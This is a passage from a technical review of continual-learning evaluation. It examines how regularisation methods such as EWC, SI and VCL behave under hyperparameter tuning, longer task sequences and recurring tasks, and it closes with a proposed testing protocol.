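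Some methods tolerate a wide range of regularisation strengths, $\lambda$. Liu and Chang varied $\lambda$ from 1,000 to 50,000 for their version of EWC on ten CIFAR-100 tasks. Accuracy peaked between 10,000 and 20,000, and they judged the method insensitive to $\lambda$. They ran the sweep only with ten tasks, so this may not hold for longer sequences.

Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, measured how well tuned hyperparameters carry over to new data. They tried 30 random combinations on one task sequence, with five class orders each, then applied the best combination unchanged to a sequence of different classes. In more than 8,000 experiments, most leading class-incremental methods failed to match their published performance, and the newest were the most affected. The main comparison mostly covered methods that use replay or growing networks, and did not include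 EWC, SI or LwF. Both sequences had the same number of tasks, so the loss from moving to a longer sequence would be additional.

The evidence is mixed. *Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning* found that the tuning procedures it compared performed about equally well on standard benchmarks, and none consistently beat tuning on the first task alone. Tuning with hindsight may therefore add little on those benchmarks. For EWC and SI, though, $\lambda$ has no effect until there is an earlier task to protect, so tuning it requires at least two tasks.

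Reinforcement learning offers a clearer test of tuning early and then running for much longer. In *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024) trained a standard game-playing agent to catch falling objects while the program swapped two of the agent's inputs every 10,000 steps. They chose settings using the first 100,000 steps (ten swaps), then ran the agent for 10 million steps (about a thousand swaps). Performance collapsed after the tuning period, whichever of three criteria they used to choose the settings.

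Tuning on the short trial selected a learning rate of 0.001, while tuning over the whole run selected 0.0001. The higher rate evidently helped early and did harm later. The agent failed in the same way at balancing a pole, a task that never changed, so long training can harm performance even without new tasks. None of these agents used EWC or SI, but setting the regularisation strength $\lambda$ involves the same trade-off between fast early learning and later stability.

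### Choosing a model without seeing the next task

Pfülb and Gepperth (2019), in *A comprehensive, application-oriented study of catastrophic forgetting in DNNs*, studied what happens when researchers may not use later tasks to choose a network's settings. They chose the network's size and other settings for the best accuracy on the first task only, then trained that network on a second task at several learning rates and tested it on both tasks together.

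They scored each run in two ways. The "best" score is the highest accuracy on both tasks at any moment during the second stage, which a learner could identify only with the first task's data. The "last" score is the accuracy when training ends. These are the results on MNIST in per cent, each for the worst of the splits of that kind:

| First task, then second | Plain, best | Plain, last | EWC, best | EWC, last |
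|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five digits, then the other five | 49 | 48 | 50 | 31 |
| Nine digits, then the tenth | 88 | 10 | 99 | 71 |
| All ten digits, then all ten shuffled | 99 | 99 | 100 | 98 |

When networks learned nine digits and then a tenth, stopping training at the best moment raised EWC's score by 28 points. It raised plain training's score by 78 points, but for a trivial reason. A network that knows nine digits already scores about 90 per cent before it starts learning the tenth, so it can get a high "best" score without learning anything new. Choosing the best moment also requires access to old data, as did the early stopping in Kirkpatrick and colleagues' ten-task test.

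EWC did not prevent forgetting when the two tasks were of equal size. Its "last" score in the worst equal split did not exceed 50 per cent on any of the nine datasets. The strict selection rule is probably not the main cause, because the network had to choose among all the classes, and weight penalties fail under that condition even with careful tuning.

Pfülb and Gepperth also show how information from later tasks can influence a test unnoticed. An earlier study had reported good results on MNIST for a method that merges separately trained networks. It used three layers of 800 units, a design already known to work well on all of MNIST, so the choice of design drew indirectly on the second task's data. When Pfülb and Gepperth chose the design using only the first task, the method did worse. As a practical remedy for EWC, they suggest keeping a small sample of old data to decide when to stop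 training.

In one study, no model forgot anything on permuted digit images, not even a plain network that failed every other test. The study therefore advises caution with permuted data, but notes that it tried only two tasks. Plain networks do forget over ten or a hundred permutations, so the two-task test made even a network with no continual-learning method look successful.

### Five requirements for a fair test

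Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, drew five requirements for evaluations from practical cases such as a rover crossing new terrain. Later inputs should resemble earlier ones closely enough to cause confident mistakes. All tasks should share one output layer, and the network should not receive task labels at test time. It should not be free to retrain on old tasks, and there should be more than two tasks. Farquhar and Gal knew of no weight penalty that had succeeded under all five requirements.

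Split MNIST with a single head is the simplest benchmark that meets these requirements. Farquhar and Gal ran it with EWC and with variational continual learning (VCL), which stores a probability distribution for each weight and penalises departures from it. Both methods completely forgot the old digits and classified only the latest pair correctly, while a form of generative replay reached 96 per cent accuracy. All the methods succeeded when each task had its own head.

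They then trained with the shared head as before but, at test time, ignored every output except those for the correct task. All the methods succeeded again. The penalties had preserved enough information for the network to tell a 0 from a 1, but this easier test did not show that the network would have labelled both as an 8 or a 9 if every output had counted.

In another comparison, Farquhar and Gal let VCL store 40 images from each task and train on them briefly before every test. After two tasks, VCL was as accurate as generative replay, but by the fifth, replay was clearly more accurate. The images, heads and training stayed the same as tasks were added, so stopping after two would have hidden the difference.

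They also explained why shuffled digits are such an easy test. When a network trained on the digits 0 to 4 was first shown 5 to 9, it gave wrong answers with almost complete confidence, and the average entropy (a measure of uncertainty) was 0.003. When a network trained on ordinary digits was first shown shuffled ones, the average entropy was 0.453. Confident mistakes produce large gradients in the output layer, which outweigh the penalty early in training. On shuffled digits the gradients start small, so the penalty influences training from the beginning.

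Multiplying VCL's penalty by 10, 100 or 1,000 did not significantly improve its results on the split version. Farquhar and Gal infer that the penalty's gradients are too small and also point in the wrong direction. If they are right, a hundred permutations test how penalties accumulate under unusually easy conditions, and SI's 82 per cent on that benchmark may overstate how well it would do on a hundred natural tasks.

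### When a short test is enough

A long test can still be unrealistic. Real cameras and sensors do not have their inputs randomly reordered a hundred times, and a method that fails such a test might do well on a hundred related tasks.

Many applications also involve few updates. Farquhar and Gal give a two-task example, in which one hospital develops a diagnostic system and another refines it on its own patients. A model that a company updates once a year would take a decade to reach ten tasks. At a loss of 1 per cent per task, its retention would still average 96 per cent. Its owners would learn more from a ten-task test on data like their own than from a hundred-task benchmark.

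Another objection is that a sound method may fail on a hundred tasks because its regularisation strength, $\lambda$, was tuned on ten. This may be partly true of EWC on MEAL's hundred kitchens. But a user who doesn't know how many tasks will come can't retune $\lambda$ for them, and a method that needs a new $\lambda$ for every sequence length is less useful than one that doesn't.

How often retuning is necessary is unclear. *Empirical investigations on WVA structural issues* (2022) studied a relative of EWC that shrinks the updates to important weights instead of adding a penalty. The best strength for this shrinking hardly depended on the number of datasets, and the study recommends tuning it on a few datasets when later ones have a similar structure. *CLOFAI* (2025), which trained networks to tell real images from generated ones, found no value of EWC's penalty strength $\lambda$ that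 worked. With $\lambda$ at 100,000, EWC forgot about as much as plain training, and at 100 million it failed to learn new tasks.

### Tasks that come back

Most benchmarks in this literature never return to earlier data, but the data from factories, news feeds and households often repeats. In *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lesort, Ostapenko and colleagues (2022) built sequences of up to 1,000 tasks, each containing a random selection of classes from one dataset. With two of CIFAR-10's ten classes per task, for example, a class returns every five tasks on average. They trained the networks without a regularisation penalty or stored data. In most experiments, they also blocked updates to the outputs for classes absent from the current task, which removes much of the pressure against predicting those classes.

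A short test on MNIST would have understated what plain training could do. During the first few tasks, the networks seemed to forget everything, as in an ordinary benchmark. Over hundreds of tasks, their accuracy on all ten digits rose until most of the training methods matched joint training.

Accuracy depended heavily on how often a class returned. In one experiment on CIFAR-100, each task contained ten classes, and some classes were common while others were rare. The table gives percentage accuracy over the last 100 of 1,000 tasks for a standard network and one 16 times as wide.

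| Share of tasks containing the class | Standard width | 16 times as wide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 to 1% | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 1 to 10% | 15.4 | 32.0 |
| More than 10% | 41.4 | 45.9 |

Classes in the top row would appear less than once in 1,000 tasks on average, so the network had probably never seen many of them. Those in the second row would appear between one and ten times, and the network retained almost nothing about them. Repetition restores knowledge of common classes but does little for the rare ones, which a user might most want a penalty to protect.

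A further experiment suggests that the network still held part of the lost knowledge. After training on unrelated tasks, it could no longer answer questions about an earlier one. But the accuracy it reached after one more pass through the earlier task's data declined only slowly as the number of unrelated tasks in between grew.

Lesort and colleagues did not test EWC, SI or LwF, so it is still unknown whether a penalty would help or hinder this gradual recovery. VCL still did badly when Farquhar and Gal cycled through single-headed split MNIST five times, but that is only 25 tasks, which may be too few for knowledge to build up.

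Repeated training can also reduce a network's ability to learn. Tomilin and colleagues trained agents without a penalty on the same ten kitchens ten times. Their measure of learning averaged 20 per cent lower in later rounds than in the first, and the share of nearly inactive units rose from 41 to 51 per cent.

### A protocol for testing longer sequences

Computing time used to be a good reason to stop at ten tasks, but for small networks it largely no longer is. Tomilin and colleagues trained on a hundred kitchen tasks in about four hours on one graphics processor.

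1. **Fix the settings on a short sequence.** Tune $\lambda$, the learning rate, the training time and the network's size on about ten tasks, using classes or environments that will not appear in the final test. Report the range searched.
2. **Extend the sequence without changing anything.** Measure at 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 tasks, in several random orders. Keep the size and difficulty of each task constant, which rules out cutting one dataset into ever smaller pieces.
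3. **Repeat with $\lambda$ retuned at each length.** Plot this as a separate curve. If it stays high while the fixed curve falls, the setting was at fault. If both fall, the method has probably reached a limit.
4. **Plot three scores at each length.** These are the scores on the first task, the latest task and the average task. A falling first-task score indicates forgetting, and a falling latest-task score indicates lost plasticity. In the invented patterns at the start of this section, these two scores separate the three cases at a hundred tasks.
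5. **Run four comparisons on the same tasks.** Use plain fine-tuning, a frozen network, a small replay store and joint training.

In *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks*, Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues (2025) partly followed the first two steps. They tuned online EWC and SI on ten permuted-MNIST tasks and then ran them on 200. Their method, which adjusts how fast each weight learns according to its uncertainty and gradually discards old information, ended with higher accuracy and learned late tasks better. Without retuned curves for EWC and SI, it is hard to say how much of the gap came from settings chosen for ten tasks.

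Plain fine-tuning sets the score that a penalty has to beat, and its score on the latest task shows whether plasticity declines even without a penalty. The frozen-network baseline trains on the first task, then fixes all the shared layers and trains only a new head for each later task. If the tasks share a head, the whole network stays fixed after the first task. A penalty that scores no higher than the frozen network has added nothing beyond preventing change, which is the failure that Ramakrishnan and colleagues had to screen out.

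The replay store should take up no more memory than the penalty's saved weights and importance values. In Ramakrishnan and colleagues' comparison, the store held about 20 megabytes, roughly five to seven times what EWC would need for networks of that size, so part of replay's lead may have come from the extra memory. If joint training's score also falls as tasks are added, the tasks have become too much for the network, and only the gap between the joint-training and penalty curves is evidence against the penalty.
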